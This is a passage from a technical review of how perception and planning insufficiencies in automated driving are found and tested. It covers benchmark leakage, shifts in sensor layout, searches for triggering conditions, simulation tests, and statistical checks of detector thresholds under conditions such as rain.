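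Failures can also cluster by place. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found that 89.6 per cent of the test scenes in NAVSIMv1 lie within 4 metres of a training scene. NAVSIMv1 is a widely used benchmark for end-to-end driving models, which turn sensor data directly into a planned path. They made a new split of the data in which training and test roads hardly overlapped, trained each model once on each split, and compared the results on 7,941 scenes that neither split had used for training. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a plan that leaves the road scores 0.

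| Model | Score, original division | Score, separate places | Scenes scoring 0, original division | Scenes scoring 0, separate places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | 5.4% | 10.6% |
| LTF | 81.0 | 77.2 | 12.1% | 15.1% |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | 2.7% | 5.5% |
| Ego-MLP (no sensors) | 64.3 | 62.8 | 28.4% | 30.1% |

Most of the three-to-six-point loss came from scenes that failed completely, while the average score of the other scenes fell by at most 1.4 points. For DiffusionDrive, the gap was 6.9 points at places that a training drive of the original version had passed and 0.7 elsewhere. The models had apparently memorised places, since those trained on the original division even drew roads that were not visible to any camera. A developer who relied on the original benchmark would have learned of many of these failures only after the car reached new streets.

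Löwens and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Driving on memory* that memorised places were unlikely to explain good planning. Poh and colleagues report that Löwens's team removed Pittsburgh from the training data and saw no drop in DrivoR's score on a benchmark that partly uses scenes re-rendered from positions away from the recorded path. Poh and colleagues also removed Pittsburgh, but they tested DiffusionDrive and LTF on recorded scenes and found a loss of about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one elsewhere. Both results could be right, because the models and tests differ. It is still unknown whether memorised places also raise scores on re-rendered scenes.

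### Errors that matter only once the car acts on them

Tests on single images do not reveal problems that arise across a sequence of images. Suppose a detector's box around a cyclist, 0.6 metres wide, jumps 0.1 metres sideways from one image to the next. Its IoU with the correct box is still about 0.71, so both images pass a test with a threshold of 0.5. But at 20 images a second, the jump looks like a sideways speed of 2 metres per second, and the planner may brake because the cyclist seems to be swerving into the lane. A tracker can smooth out such jumps, but it will then react later to a cyclist who really does swerve.

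Conversely, many perception errors have no effect on the drive. *nuReasoning* (2026), a data set of rare driving situations, therefore selects only scenes in which an unusual object makes the car respond, for example by braking. A mattress is as hard to detect beside the road as in the lane, but failing to detect it matters far more when it is in the lane.

Path accuracy is only loosely related to collision rate, so measuring accuracy alone can miss places where a model collides more often. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports a test of SparseDrive, a model that combines detection, mapping and planning, trained only on Boston data from the nuScenes dataset. In Boston, its planned path deviated from the recorded one by 0.61 metres on average, and its collision rate was 0.01 per cent. In two districts of Singapore, One-North and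 Queenstown, the deviations were almost equal, at 1.06 and 1.08 metres, but the collision rates were 0.45 and 0.10 per cent.

Poh and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they split nuScenes so that the training and test locations did not overlap. SparseDrive's detection mAP fell from 0.418 to 0.328 and its average path error rose by about a quarter, from 0.61 to 0.76 metres, while its collision rate rose about tenfold, from 0.08 to 0.79 per cent. Part of the change may come from the test scenes, which also differ between the original and new splits.

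Even these tests leave out the car's motion because they are open-loop. A program compares the model's plan with a recording, then supplies the next recorded image whatever the model planned. If a car on the road drifts half a metre to the left, its next image comes from half a metre further left, where the model may do worse and drift again. Only a closed-loop test, in which the plan moves a simulated or real car, can show whether such an error grows or the model corrects it.

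### Roads, objects and sensors change

A test that is adequate at release can be out of date a year later because road traffic changes. Adee gives the example of delivery robots, which are slowly becoming part of it. Roadworks also change streets overnight. *Dash2Sim* (2026) describes work zones in which a car may meet temporary signs, a lane closure that contradicts its stored map and a worker directing traffic with a paddle. Each is unusual, and the car has to deal with all of them at once.

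Manufacturers also transfer detectors between cars. Moving one from a sport utility vehicle (SUV) to a small car means mounting the cameras lower and closer together. Embacher, who works at Mercedes-Benz, and colleagues simulated this change by recording the same scenes from both sets of camera positions, with the second set 50 centimetres lower. They found that detectors trained on one set lost significant accuracy on the other, although the streets, traffic and weather were identical. Lidar detectors have a similar problem. A detector tuned to one sensor layout often performs much worse on another, according to *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection* (2025).

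*Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception* (Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to 14 simulated camera arrangements and four detectors. Three of the detectors failed almost completely when the cameras' field of view differed from that in training. Training on a mixture of six arrangements did not solve the problem. On three arrangements outside the mixture, the detector's mAP was 38, 71 and 48 per cent lower than that of the same type of detector trained specifically on each one. The detectors averaged only 0.09 to 0.16 mAP even on familiar arrangements, so the percentages may not apply to a production system. The results do suggest that a manufacturer cannot treat a new camera position as a minor change.

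### Could developers find most of them earlier?

Better analysis, better simulation and larger models would each help with some of the five reasons for late discovery, though one could argue that late discovery reflects poor methods and that these improvements would reveal most insufficiencies before release.

Better analysis helps most when failures cluster under particular conditions. Once someone has labelled the test images by glare, district or traffic density, a program can calculate a separate failure rate for each group. Analysis can also help predict which planned changes will be difficult. Bader and colleagues calculated the distance between camera arrangements from the cameras' positions, directions and fields of view, then used it to rank how difficult each transfer would be. For three detectors, the ranking agreed well with the measured losses on new arrangements (rank correlations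 of 0.72 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement). For the fourth, the correlation was only 0.10. Analysis can reduce the gaps in a specification, but it cannot show that none remain or how often an unrecorded condition occurs. In Adee's study, even the role of traffic density became clear only from recordings in which the system had already missed vehicles.

Simulation lets developers test a model on a rare condition as often as they need, provided they think to simulate it. If the model fails in half of its encounters with the boat, ten independent simulated encounters have a 99.9 per cent chance of revealing the failure. Closed-loop simulation also exposes errors that matter only once the car moves. *Dash2Sim* builds such simulations from ordinary dashcam videos, including some of work zones, and *CoLT-Drive* inserts rare objects into otherwise unchanged scenes to test whether the driving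 decision changes as it should.

Someone still has to choose to simulate the boat, and the simulated image has to cause the same errors as a real one. *CityGen* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well generated images could prepare a detector for a new city. A detector trained only on Singapore scored an mAP of 10.18 (out of 100) in Boston. One trained on both cities, with more than twice as many real images, scored 16.45. Adding generated images in the style of Boston to the Singapore training data raised the score to 13.06, closing a little under half of the gap. Generated images based on descriptions of Singapore raised it from 10.18 to 11.24, so part of the gain did not depend on Boston. The Boston style came from unlabelled videos of the city, which developers can collect only for a place they already have in mind.

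If they know the destination city, they can also adapt the planner before release. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports that driving policies from Singapore improved greatly in Boston and Pittsburgh without recordings of local human drivers. Such adaptation makes a planned move to another city less risky, but it does not address conditions that first appear after the move.

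Larger models could make the incomplete specification matter less. A model trained on a broad collection of images and text may recognise a horse-drawn carriage even if no driving data set contains one. But *CoLT-Drive* warns that further training on driving data can weaken a small model's general knowledge of rare objects, which would remove part of this benefit. Better models can also fail in new places. DrivoR, the best of the four models that Poh and colleagues tested, failed completely in 5.5 per cent of scenes after training on places separate from the test places, about as often as DiffusionDrive did after training on the original division of the data.

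A more capable model may also be harder to test. If the model failed in only one in 20 encounters with the boat, the car would be ten times safer in this condition. About 98 per cent of 500,000-kilometre test campaigns would then end without a failure, while the fleet could still have one about every 33 days on average.

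## Searching for insufficiencies in simulation and recorded data

Simulation reveals failures only under conditions that someone thinks to simulate, so a search starts by listing conditions that might trigger an insufficiency. Developers then turn the list into test scenarios, run the model, group its errors and judge what the tests have not covered.

### Listing candidate triggering conditions

ISO 21448 devotes a clause to identifying potential functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions, and provides a non-exhaustive list of scenario factors as a starting point. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2021) observed that the standard gave no concrete method for finding new triggering conditions. The master's thesis *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448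 Compliance* (Wan, 2025) reported that there was still no mature method.

The simplest approach is to ask experts, who reason from the sensor, the setting and the kind of error. Adee expects them to name tin cans and steel bridges as causes when a radar reports phantom objects on a highway. They may name weather, exhaust gases and reflections when a lidar misplaces objects in a city. Such a list is quick to make but includes only the causes the experts thought of.

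An ontology puts the experts' knowledge in a form a program can use. It formally describes the kinds of things in a domain and how they relate, for example that a van is a vehicle, that vehicles have colours and that rain wets the road. *An Ontology-based Method to Identify Triggering Conditions for Perception Insufficiency* (Xing, Jia and colleagues, 2022) uses one. Wan's ontology links scenarios, functional insufficiencies and hazardous manoeuvres, and a tool generates triggering conditions from the links. Such a program will not miss a combination of entries through fatigue, but it cannot generate a condition involving boats if nobody has entered them.

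System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the commands that control the car. The analyst draws a control structure, which shows who or what gives each command and what feedback the giver relies on. For each command, the analyst asks when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, mistime it or end it too soon, and then looks for possible causes. In the van example, the planner withholds braking because its feedback shows an empty lane, possibly because of glare. Yang worked out a control structure for a highway pilot, a function that drives the car by itself on motorways.

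STPA ties every candidate to a driving action, which the other lists need not do. ISO suggests it for SOTIF, but *Tailoring STPA for SOTIF* first had to map STPA's terms to those of the standard and extend the method. A review of earlier searches in *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives a reason for such care. It describes an STPA study of lane keeping in which some of the listed triggering conditions do not seem to be triggering conditions. It also describes a scenario-based study of adaptive cruise control that analysed sensing but not planning.

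These three methods use no driving data, so they cannot show that a listed condition is harmless or that an important one is missing.

### A Bayesian network for the cars a lidar missed

Adee and colleagues use a Bayesian network to check an expert list against recordings. A Bayesian network is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, with a table of probabilities for each effect. Adee's thesis applies the method to a test car with four roof-mounted lidar sensors and a neural network that detects other cars.

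Two lidar experts and two safety researchers helped draw up the diagram. They assumed that the detector is more likely to miss a car if something hides it (occlusion), if it lies partly outside the field of view (truncation) or if the road causes reflections. Weather acts indirectly by changing the road surface and the light, which affect reflections.

A program then filled in the tables by counting cases in a randomly chosen 80 per cent of the data. If the detector missed 20 of 1,000 cars that were fully visible, inside the field of view and free of reflections, the estimated probability of a miss in these conditions would be 2 per cent.

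The program searched the other 20 per cent of the data for surprises. For each car, it looked up the estimated probability of what had happened and calculated the p-value, which is the share of training cases that were at least as improbable. A case counted as rare if its p-value was at most 5 per cent, and the program flagged a scene if more than 5 per cent of its cars were rare cases. One rare case was therefore enough in a scene with fewer than 20 cars. The tests flagged 3.68 per cent of the test scenes on average, few enough for people to examine.

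In the test for missed cars, the experts could not explain 29 of the flagged scenes and accepted them as chance. In 33 others they noted possible triggering conditions. They cited traffic density and vehicle dimensions 20 times each, and cars loaded on a trailer five times. Eight times they found a labelling error, which is a flaw in the test data.

Adee then changed the diagram, refilled the tables and counted the flagged scenes again. If a new cause explains some of the surprises, fewer scenes should be flagged.

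| Change to the diagram | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density affects misses | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects occlusion | −49.5% | Accepted |
| Type of road (highway or urban) affects misses | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
| Vehicle activity (such as parked or moving) affects misses | +29.0% | Rejected |
| Truncation no longer affects misses | +0.5% | Inconclusive |

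The effect of road type remained undecided because 199,645 data points came from highways and only 863 from urban roads. Adee retested only frequent candidates for which the data already had labels, which excluded the vehicles' dimensions. The retests also used the same recordings in which the candidates had been found, so new recordings would give stronger confirmation.

Traffic density affects both occlusion and misses, so it distorts the apparent effect of occlusion on misses. In one area, 40 to 60 metres along the road and 30 to 40 metres to the side, the detector missed 79 per cent of largely hidden cars. After adjustment for traffic density, the figure was 95 per cent. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the detector misses 75 per cent of largely hidden cars in dense traffic and all of them in light traffic. If 84 per cent of the largely hidden cars were in dense traffic, the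 raw rate is 0.84 × 0.75 + 0.16 × 1 = 0.79. If dense traffic makes up only 20 per cent of all recordings, weighting the two rates by that share gives an adjusted rate of 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.95.

Adee warns that a team with a limit of 80 per cent could wrongly accept the raw figure. Whether accepting it would be wrong depends on what the limit is for. The adjusted figure better describes the effect of occlusion itself, while the raw figure better predicts misses on the same roads in the same traffic.

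### Turning the list into test scenarios

To test a listed condition such as "low sun", a simulator needs concrete values, such as a sun 5 degrees above the horizon and straight ahead, with a van at a stated distance. *Ontology-based test generation for automated and autonomous driving* describes how to automate this step. A program converts an ontology into an input model for combination testing, generates abstract test cases from that model and maps them to concrete ones that a simulator can run.

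Testing each condition alone misses failures that occur only when several conditions combine. For example, a detector might handle low sun, a pale van and a wet windscreen, alone or in pairs, but fail when all three occur together. If the developers have listed six factors with four levels each, testing every combination takes 4⁶ = 4,096 tests.

Testing every pair of levels takes far fewer tests than testing every full combination. Six factors with four levels each form 15 pairs of factors, and each pair has 16 combinations of levels, which makes 240 combinations to cover. Each test covers 15 of them, one for each pair of factors. Covering all 240 therefore takes at least 16 tests, and a well-constructed set needs about 20.

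However, these 20 tests may well miss the van. Sun, colour and windscreen have 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations of levels, so 20 tests leave at least 44 untried. For six factors at four levels, a suitable set of 64 tests covers every combination of any three factors. These tests take little computing time in simulation, so there is little reason to stop at pairs. More factors or finer levels require more tests, though, and the tests can still miss a failure that requires a combination of four factors.

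The values tested for each parameter matter as much as their combinations. Glare may occur only when the sun is within a few degrees of straight ahead, so a test that moves the sun in steps of 120 degrees can easily miss it. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) describes a method that adds sampling of parameter values to combination testing, but reports that the method still depends on expert knowledge and on how developers choose the parameters.

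### Where to run the model

Developers can run the scenarios in four ways, and none of them can replace the others.

| Method | What developers can vary | What it cannot reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded drives | The choice of places, times and traffic, all with real sensor data | Conditions nobody recorded, and the images that would follow if the car acted differently |
| Recorded images with synthetic corruption | The strength of noise, darkness or haze in an otherwise identical scene | Side effects such as a wet road, slower traffic or longer braking distances |
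| Simulation | Weather, light, objects and speed, separately or together, and the car's own actions | The full detail of real images, sensors and weather |
| Track tests | Distance, speed and the position of dummy obstacles, with real sensors and brakes | The variety of public traffic, most weather on demand and thousands of repetitions |

Designing the data set can fill some of the gaps in recorded drives. *Using ontologies for dataset engineering in automotive AI applications* proposes an ontology of the model's input domain, which developers can use to tailor data sets to particular validation tests.

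### Night, rain and a parked ambulance

Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested every combination of a short list of conditions in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A simulated car drives toward a stop sign at 30 miles per hour in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Five detectors process its camera images, and each gives a confidence that a stop sign is present. A program sets any value below 0.20 to zero, then averages the five. The average must reach 0.75 before the car is within its stopping distance of the sign, and must then stay at or above that level.

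They calculate the stopping distance in metres as

sr/3.6 + s²/(250f)

where s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction coefficient of the road. At 48.3 km/h, with a reaction time of one second and a friction coefficient of 0.75 for dry asphalt, the car covers 13.4 metres before it brakes and 12.4 metres while braking. In the simulations they use a total of 25.55 metres.

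The first set of tests varied cloud, rain, fog and the sun's direction and height at three levels each, and combined them with four degrees of occlusion, which makes 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. Another 1,056 scenarios added more extreme weather and further obstacles, including trees and altered signs. Of the weather factors, fog and the height of the sun had the greatest effect. Many scenarios caused no trouble, but those with an ambulance parked partly in front of the sign did:

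| Conditions | Average confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which it reaches 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day, nothing in front of the sign | Above 0.75 | Before 25.55 m |
| Clear day, ambulance | About 0 | 13.55 m |
| Cloudy day, heavy rain, ambulance | 0.05 | 11 to 12 m |
| Night, heavy rain, ambulance | About 0 | 12.55 m |
| Night, cloud, some rain and fog, ambulance | About 0 | 11 to 12 m |

The car travels 13.4 metres during its reaction time, so it would reach the sign before braking in the clear-day case and pass it in the others. The ambulance causes most of the delay, since night and rain shorten the detection distance by only another metre or two. However, night and rain also make detection less stable. In the rainy night, the average rose to 0.68 at 16.55 metres, then fell to 0.55 at 13.55 metres before recovering. An engineer would also have to compare rainy nights with and without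 the ambulance to find out how much the factors reinforce each other.

Vassilev and colleagues used the stopping distance for dry roads in every scenario, so the rain scenarios are more lenient than they appear. With a friction coefficient of 0.25 for wet asphalt, their formula gives a stopping distance of 50.7 metres. A detector that recognised the sign at 30 metres in heavy rain would have passed, but the car might not have been able to stop in time.

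The 972 scenarios omitted a familiar condition, a low sun in front of the car. The sun's direction was 0, 120 or 240 degrees, where 180 is straight ahead, and its height was either 10 degrees below the horizon or at least 23 degrees above it. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that testing all combinations prevented them from trying more factors or finer steps, and suggest random sampling or a search guided by the worst results.

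Failing the criterion also does not necessarily mean that the detectors missed the sign. If four detectors are 90 per cent confident and the fifth finds nothing, the average confidence is 72 per cent and the scenario fails. The detectors were trained on a general collection of photographs, not on images from the car's own camera, so the distances do not describe the performance of any vehicle on sale.

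Two runs with a real car, whose driver stayed in control, gave limited support. At 25 miles per hour, with a person standing partly in front of the sign, the average confidence stayed at about zero until the car was within its stopping distance of 19 metres. During that time, none of the five detectors found the sign, so a monitor that relied on disagreement between models would not have detected the failure. The average passed 0.75 only just before the car was 13 metres away. At 10 miles per hour, confidence dropped from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 metres and recovered at 7. Vassilev and colleagues call this unsafe, but the stopping distance was only 6 metres, so a planner that waited for confidence to recover could still have stopped comfortably.

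### Noise limits for different manoeuvres

In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested Alpamayo R1 on recorded drives with synthetic corruption added. Alpamayo R1 is a vision-language-action model that takes camera images and returns a planned path and a written explanation, such as "slow down because the lead vehicle is braking". Both researchers work at NVIDIA, which makes the model. They corrupted each of 1,996 clips in eight ways: random pixel noise at four strengths (10, 30, 50 and 70), darkening, brightening, and fog at two densities. This gave 15,968 comparisons between a corrupted clip and the clean one.

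For each kind of manoeuvre, Priyadershi and Frtunikj looked for the strongest noise at which the average distance between the planned and recorded paths stayed within 15 per cent of its value on clean images. Across all clips, this limit was a noise strength of 50. They then measured how far the noise had moved the planned path. In the 5,443 comparisons where the explanation changed, the path moved about five times as far as in the rest. They used a statistical model to sort these changes into six bands, and call the top two "high-severity".

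| Manoeuvre | Clips | Noise limit (95% confidence interval) | High-severity share when the explanation changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the lane | 213 | 50 (10 to 70) | 2.9% |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 50 (30 to 70) | 3.0% |
| Passing | 177 | 70 (30 to 70) | 3.3% |
| Turning right | 40 | 70 (50 to 70) | 6.8% |
| Stop signals | 302 | 70 (50 to 70) | 11.8% |
| Intersections | 344 | 70 (50 to 70) | 8.8% |

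Priyadershi and Frtunikj conclude that a single noise limit is too strict for four of the six manoeuvres. Their evidence is thin, because the confidence intervals overlap and the one for lane keeping spans the whole range tested. The general limit was 50 rather than 70 because the average error for all classified clips at noise level 70 was 2.214 metres, half a centimetre above the allowed 2.209. The 15 per cent allowance also permits a larger increase in error where the model is already less accurate, about 37 centimetres at stop signals compared with 20 in lane keeping.

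The difference in severity is larger and more useful. The explanation changed about equally often at stop signals and in lane keeping, in 25 and 26 per cent of comparisons, but high-severity changes occurred in about 2.9 per cent of all stop-signal comparisons and 0.8 per cent of those for lane keeping. This is plausible, since a change of decision at a stop signal means driving on instead of stopping, whereas in lane keeping it means drifting a little. The noise limits alone would have suggested that stop signals were the safer case.

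Priyadershi and Frtunikj stress that "high-severity" refers to a distance between two plans, not to a collision or a broken rule. They tested each corruption separately and only in open loop, and they did not test frozen or delayed images.

### Grouping the errors

A run of this size produces thousands of errors, many of which have the same trigger. Developers can group them by removing one condition at a time from each failing scenario until they reach the smallest combination that still causes the failure. In the stop-sign tests, the model still fails when rain and night are removed, but succeeds once the ambulance is removed too. The developers would classify these cases as occlusion first and examine the effect of weather separately.

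Grouping misses by position is also useful. Adee divided the area around the test car into cells 20 metres long and 10 metres wide and calculated a miss rate for each. Misses were less frequent close to the car. For rare conditions many cells were empty, and an empty cell must not be mistaken for one without errors.

Developers can also group errors by how they unfold over time, because detecting a sign too late, losing it after detection and never detecting it may need different remedies. Similar average effects can also hide differences in how often severe changes occur. In Priyadershi and Frtunikj's data, strong noise and brightening moved the plan by similar amounts on average when the explanation changed, but high-severity changes made up 7.5 per cent of these cases under noise and 4.9 per cent under brightening.

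### Judging what the search has left uncovered

Some gaps are easy to count, including conditions the developers never tested, pairs and triples of levels that no scenario contained, and conditions with too little data, such as the urban condition, for which Adee had 863 data points. Deciding how many tests they need to show that the model meets its target under one condition is a separate statistical question.

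These counts leave out any conditions missing from the list. The 29 scenes that Adee's experts could not explain are a better clue to them, since Adee warns that these scenes may contain triggering conditions nobody recognised. Developers can also check whether new recordings keep adding to the list. If they found three new conditions in the latest thousand kilometres, they will probably find another soon.

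A search can also mislead even when it looks thorough, and unrealistic synthetic rain is a common cause. CARLA simplifies weather, and its camera images stay sharp at speeds at which a real camera would blur them. In one of the stop-sign scenarios, the sun dazzles the camera from 10 degrees below the horizon, where it could not dazzle a real one. Developers can detect such problems by comparing the model's errors in synthetic rain with those in real rain of similar strength, or by checking whether training on synthetic rain improves the results only in synthetic rain. Real recordings can mislead too. Rain raised the miss rate only slightly in Adee's data, which Adee attributes to the rain having been light.

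Developers who choose the test scenarios for their own model tend to test what they had in mind when they built it. If every failure they find fits a category they listed at the start, the list may have missed some. Testers from outside the project can check this by choosing scenarios from the same operational design domain without seeing the list. If they find many more failures per hundred scenarios than the developers did, the list was too narrow.

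Nearly identical images in the training and test data inflate the results of tests on recordings. At 20 images a second, a car travelling at 20 metres per second moves one metre between images. If a program randomly assigns 80 per cent of the images to training, the probability that at least one of a test image's two neighbours is in the training data is 1 − 0.2², or 96 per cent. The error rate rises sharply when developers divide the data by drive or by place instead of by image, as it did for the planners that Poh and colleagues tested.

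Finally, errors that don't affect how the car drives, such as missed parked cars behind a crash barrier, can make it harder to find the few that do. To sort them, developers can replace the wrong output with the correct one and rerun the planner. If the car would have done the same thing, fixing the error is less urgent, although the same kind of error may matter in a scenario where a missed parked car pulls out.

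## Deciding whether a performance target holds under a triggering condition

A detector's performance target allows for some errors, and the detector makes errors in clear weather as well as in rain. A search of test data may therefore find dozens of errors in rain without showing whether a detector that met its target in clear weather also meets it in rain. ISO 21448 offers little help in deciding this, because its example of a statistical argument assumes a single environment. Patel and Jung propose a test and try it on lidar-based car detectors.

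### Rejecting uncertain detections

The detector is an ensemble of four networks with the same design, trained from different random starting points. Where at least three networks find a car in roughly the same place, a program merges their boxes into one detection and calculates two measures of its uncertainty. The spatial indicator is 1 minus the average IoU between pairs of boxes, so it rises when the boxes differ more in position or size. The existence indicator is 1 minus the average confidence of the four networks, counting zero for a network that found nothing.

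The program passes a detection to the motion planner only if the detection's uncertainty is at or below a threshold. Lowering the threshold removes more wrong detections, but also more correct ones. A detection counts as wrong if it does not match a labelled car with an IoU of at least 0.5.

The performance target limits the false acceptance proportion (FAP). For each frame, which here means one lidar scan, the program calculates

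accepted wrong detections / all accepted detections

and the FAP is the average of this share over all frames. A frame with no accepted detections counts as zero. Because every frame has the same weight, the FAP can differ greatly from the overall share of wrong detections. Suppose the program accepts ten detections in one frame, one of them wrong, and a single wrong detection in the next. The FAP is (0.1 + 1)/2 = 55 per cent, although only 2 of the 11 accepted detections, or 18 per cent, are wrong.

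### Selecting a threshold with a guarantee

Patel and Jung choose the threshold with a method from *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021), developed for machine-learning models in general. For each candidate threshold, they assume that the FAP exceeds the limit α and calculate a p-value, which bounds the probability of results at least as good as those recorded if that assumption were true. The candidate passes if the p-value is no higher than a chosen error probability δ, here 5 per cent.

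The simplest formula for the p-value, given in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), is

p = e^(−2n(α − R)²)

where n is the number of independent frames and R is the measured FAP, provided R is below α. With a limit of 10 per cent and 1,500 frames, a measured FAP of 7 per cent gives p = 0.067 and the candidate fails, while 6 per cent gives p = 0.008 and it passes. For a limit of 1 per cent the formula is too crude, since even 1,500 frames without a single wrong detection give p = 0.74. Patel and Jung use a sharper formula from Angelopoulos and colleagues, which in the error-free case reduces to (1 − α)^n. For the same 1,500 frames, this is less than one in a million.

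Testing a hundred candidates would normally give a bad one a hundred chances to pass by luck. Angelopoulos and colleagues avoid this by fixing the order of the candidates beforehand and stopping at the first failure. Patel and Jung start with the lowest threshold, at which the program accepts very little, and work upwards. They can select a threshold that breaks the limit only if the first such threshold in the sequence passes its test, which happens with a probability of at most 5 per cent. The selected threshold therefore meets the limit with a probability of at least 95 per cent.

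This guarantee holds only if the frames are independent and come from the same distribution as those the car will encounter, so it does not cover a threshold selected in clear weather and then used in rain.

### Three possible outcomes

To find out whether the threshold also works in rain, Patel and Jung apply it unchanged to recordings made in rain and calculate a 95 per cent confidence interval for the FAP there. Its lower end is L and its upper end is U. For a limit of 10 per cent, the outcomes could look like this:

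| Interval for the FAP in rain | Outcome | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 8 per cent | Applicable (U ≤ α) | Use the threshold in rain, provided enough real cars still reach the planner |
| 13 to 21 per cent | Not applicable (L > α) | Select a separate threshold for rain, find one that works in both conditions, restrict the ODD or compensate elsewhere in the vehicle |
| 7 to 14 per cent | Not determined (L ≤ α < U) | Record more rain and treat the condition as unverified |

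If even the lowest candidate threshold fails in clear weather, there is none to transfer. A separate threshold for rain also requires the car to recognise rain while driving, and it will sometimes get this wrong.

The probability of wrongly declaring the target applicable or not applicable is at most 2.5 per cent for one test. A safety argument that relies on ten such outcomes would need an error probability of at most 0.25 per cent for each. A result of "not determined" is not reassuring, since the true FAP may be above the limit.

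### What the test found

Patel and Jung trained ensembles of PointPillars, a common lidar detector that groups points into vertical columns, on the public datasets nuScenes and KITTI. KITTI consists of daytime drives around Karlsruhe. They compared near with far distances on each dataset, clear weather with rain on nuScenes, and the two datasets with each other. They transferred thresholds in both directions for both indicators and repeated everything with five random splits of the data.

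Before calculating any outcome, they fixed target limits of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 per cent, and two exploratory limits of 5 and 10 per cent to see how the test behaves where the data are less scarce. No threshold passed the selection at 0.1 or 0.01 per cent. The limits of 1, 5 and 10 per cent gave 4 × 2 × 2 × 5 × 3 = 240 outcomes.

With each frame counted as independent, 168 of the 240 outcomes were either applicable or not applicable. At the 1 per cent limit, only the transfer of the spatial threshold from nuScenes to KITTI exceeded the limit in all five divisions. No transfer between clear weather and rain exceeded it. At 10 per cent, transfers into far distance and into rain exceeded the limit in at least four of the five divisions for at least one indicator, while transfers in the opposite directions always stayed within it.

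When they counted each recorded sequence as one independent unit, only 5 of the 240 outcomes were decided. All five were applicable, and all were on nuScenes at the 10 per cent limit.

The thresholds that met the 1 per cent limit after a transfer kept at most 29 per cent of the correct detections, and some kept almost none. A frame with no accepted detections counts as zero, so if fewer than 1 per cent of frames contain an accepted detection, the target is met even if all of those detections are wrong. Thresholds selected directly in the second condition kept a median of no more than 33 per cent of the correct detections, so the transfer was not the main cause of the loss.

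These percentages refer only to cars that the ensemble had found. On nuScenes, the merged detections matched 39.8 per cent of the labelled cars, which include distant and hidden ones. Keeping 29 per cent of the matched cars would leave about 12 per cent of the labelled cars for the planner. The test limits only wrong detections, but for the broken-down van in the earlier example, the dangerous error is a missed detection. Patel and Jung recommend a second target for the share of labelled cars that reach the planner, tested under the same conditions. Without this target, an assessor could approve a detector for use in rain because it reports hardly any cars in those conditions.

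### A quality score that did not warn of rain

Developers often judge an uncertainty measure by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong detection has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. An AUROC that does not fall in rain does not show that the uncertainty threshold still works there, because the AUROC depends only on how the detections rank by uncertainty.

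The following transfers led to not-applicable outcomes for at least some limits:

| Transfer and indicator | AUROC | Wrong detections before any threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI, spatial | 0.915 → 0.845 | 34% → 76% |
| Near to far, nuScenes, spatial | 0.729 → 0.655 | 19% → 51% |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes, existence | 0.844 → 0.856 | 33% → 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI, spatial | 0.749 → 0.905 | 35% → 55% |

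In rain, the AUROC rose slightly, yet the FAP at the threshold chosen for the 10 per cent limit rose from 0.09 to 0.17. The threshold rejected nearly the same shares of correct and wrong detections as in clear weather, but there were more wrong detections before it was applied.

A rough calculation shows how the initial share of wrong detections affects the share after the threshold. In clear weather, 33 per cent of detections were wrong before the threshold was applied, and 12 per cent of those that passed it were wrong. A wrong detection was therefore about 28 per cent as likely to pass as a correct one. If this ratio stays the same while the initial share of wrong detections rises to 42 per cent, the share after the threshold becomes 0.42 × 0.28 / (0.42 × 0.28 + 0.58), or about 17 per cent, which matches the 17 per cent Patel and Jung measured. The FAP rose more steeply than this share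 because the wrong detections were also spread differently over the frames.

The AUROC was even more misleading for comparisons between the datasets. The spatial indicator separated correct from wrong detections much better on KITTI, but its values there were lower throughout. The threshold from nuScenes was therefore too lenient for KITTI, where it accepted about 25 per cent of the wrong detections, compared with 8 per cent on nuScenes. AUROC depends only on the order of the values, so it does not reflect such a shift. Far distance was the only condition under which the AUROC fell along with the detector's ability to meet the limit.

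### How many recordings are enough

An assessor can calculate before any recording begins how much data the test will need at the very least. Suppose each independent unit either contains a false acceptance or does not, and the true rate lies just above the limit α. The probability that a single unit is free of false acceptances is then about 1 − α, and the probability that all n units are is about (1 − α)^n. To rule out such a detector with error probability δ, the assessor needs

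(1 − α)^n ≤ δ

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − α), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the zero-failure bound:

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

For small limits and δ = 0.05, this is about 3/α, the same factor of three as in the earlier calculation for unintended braking. For a limit of 1 per cent, selecting a threshold at δ = 0.05 takes at least 299 units. Testing the threshold takes 368, because the 5 per cent error probability is split equally between the two ends of the confidence interval. The selection and test data must be separate, so each condition needs 667 units in total.

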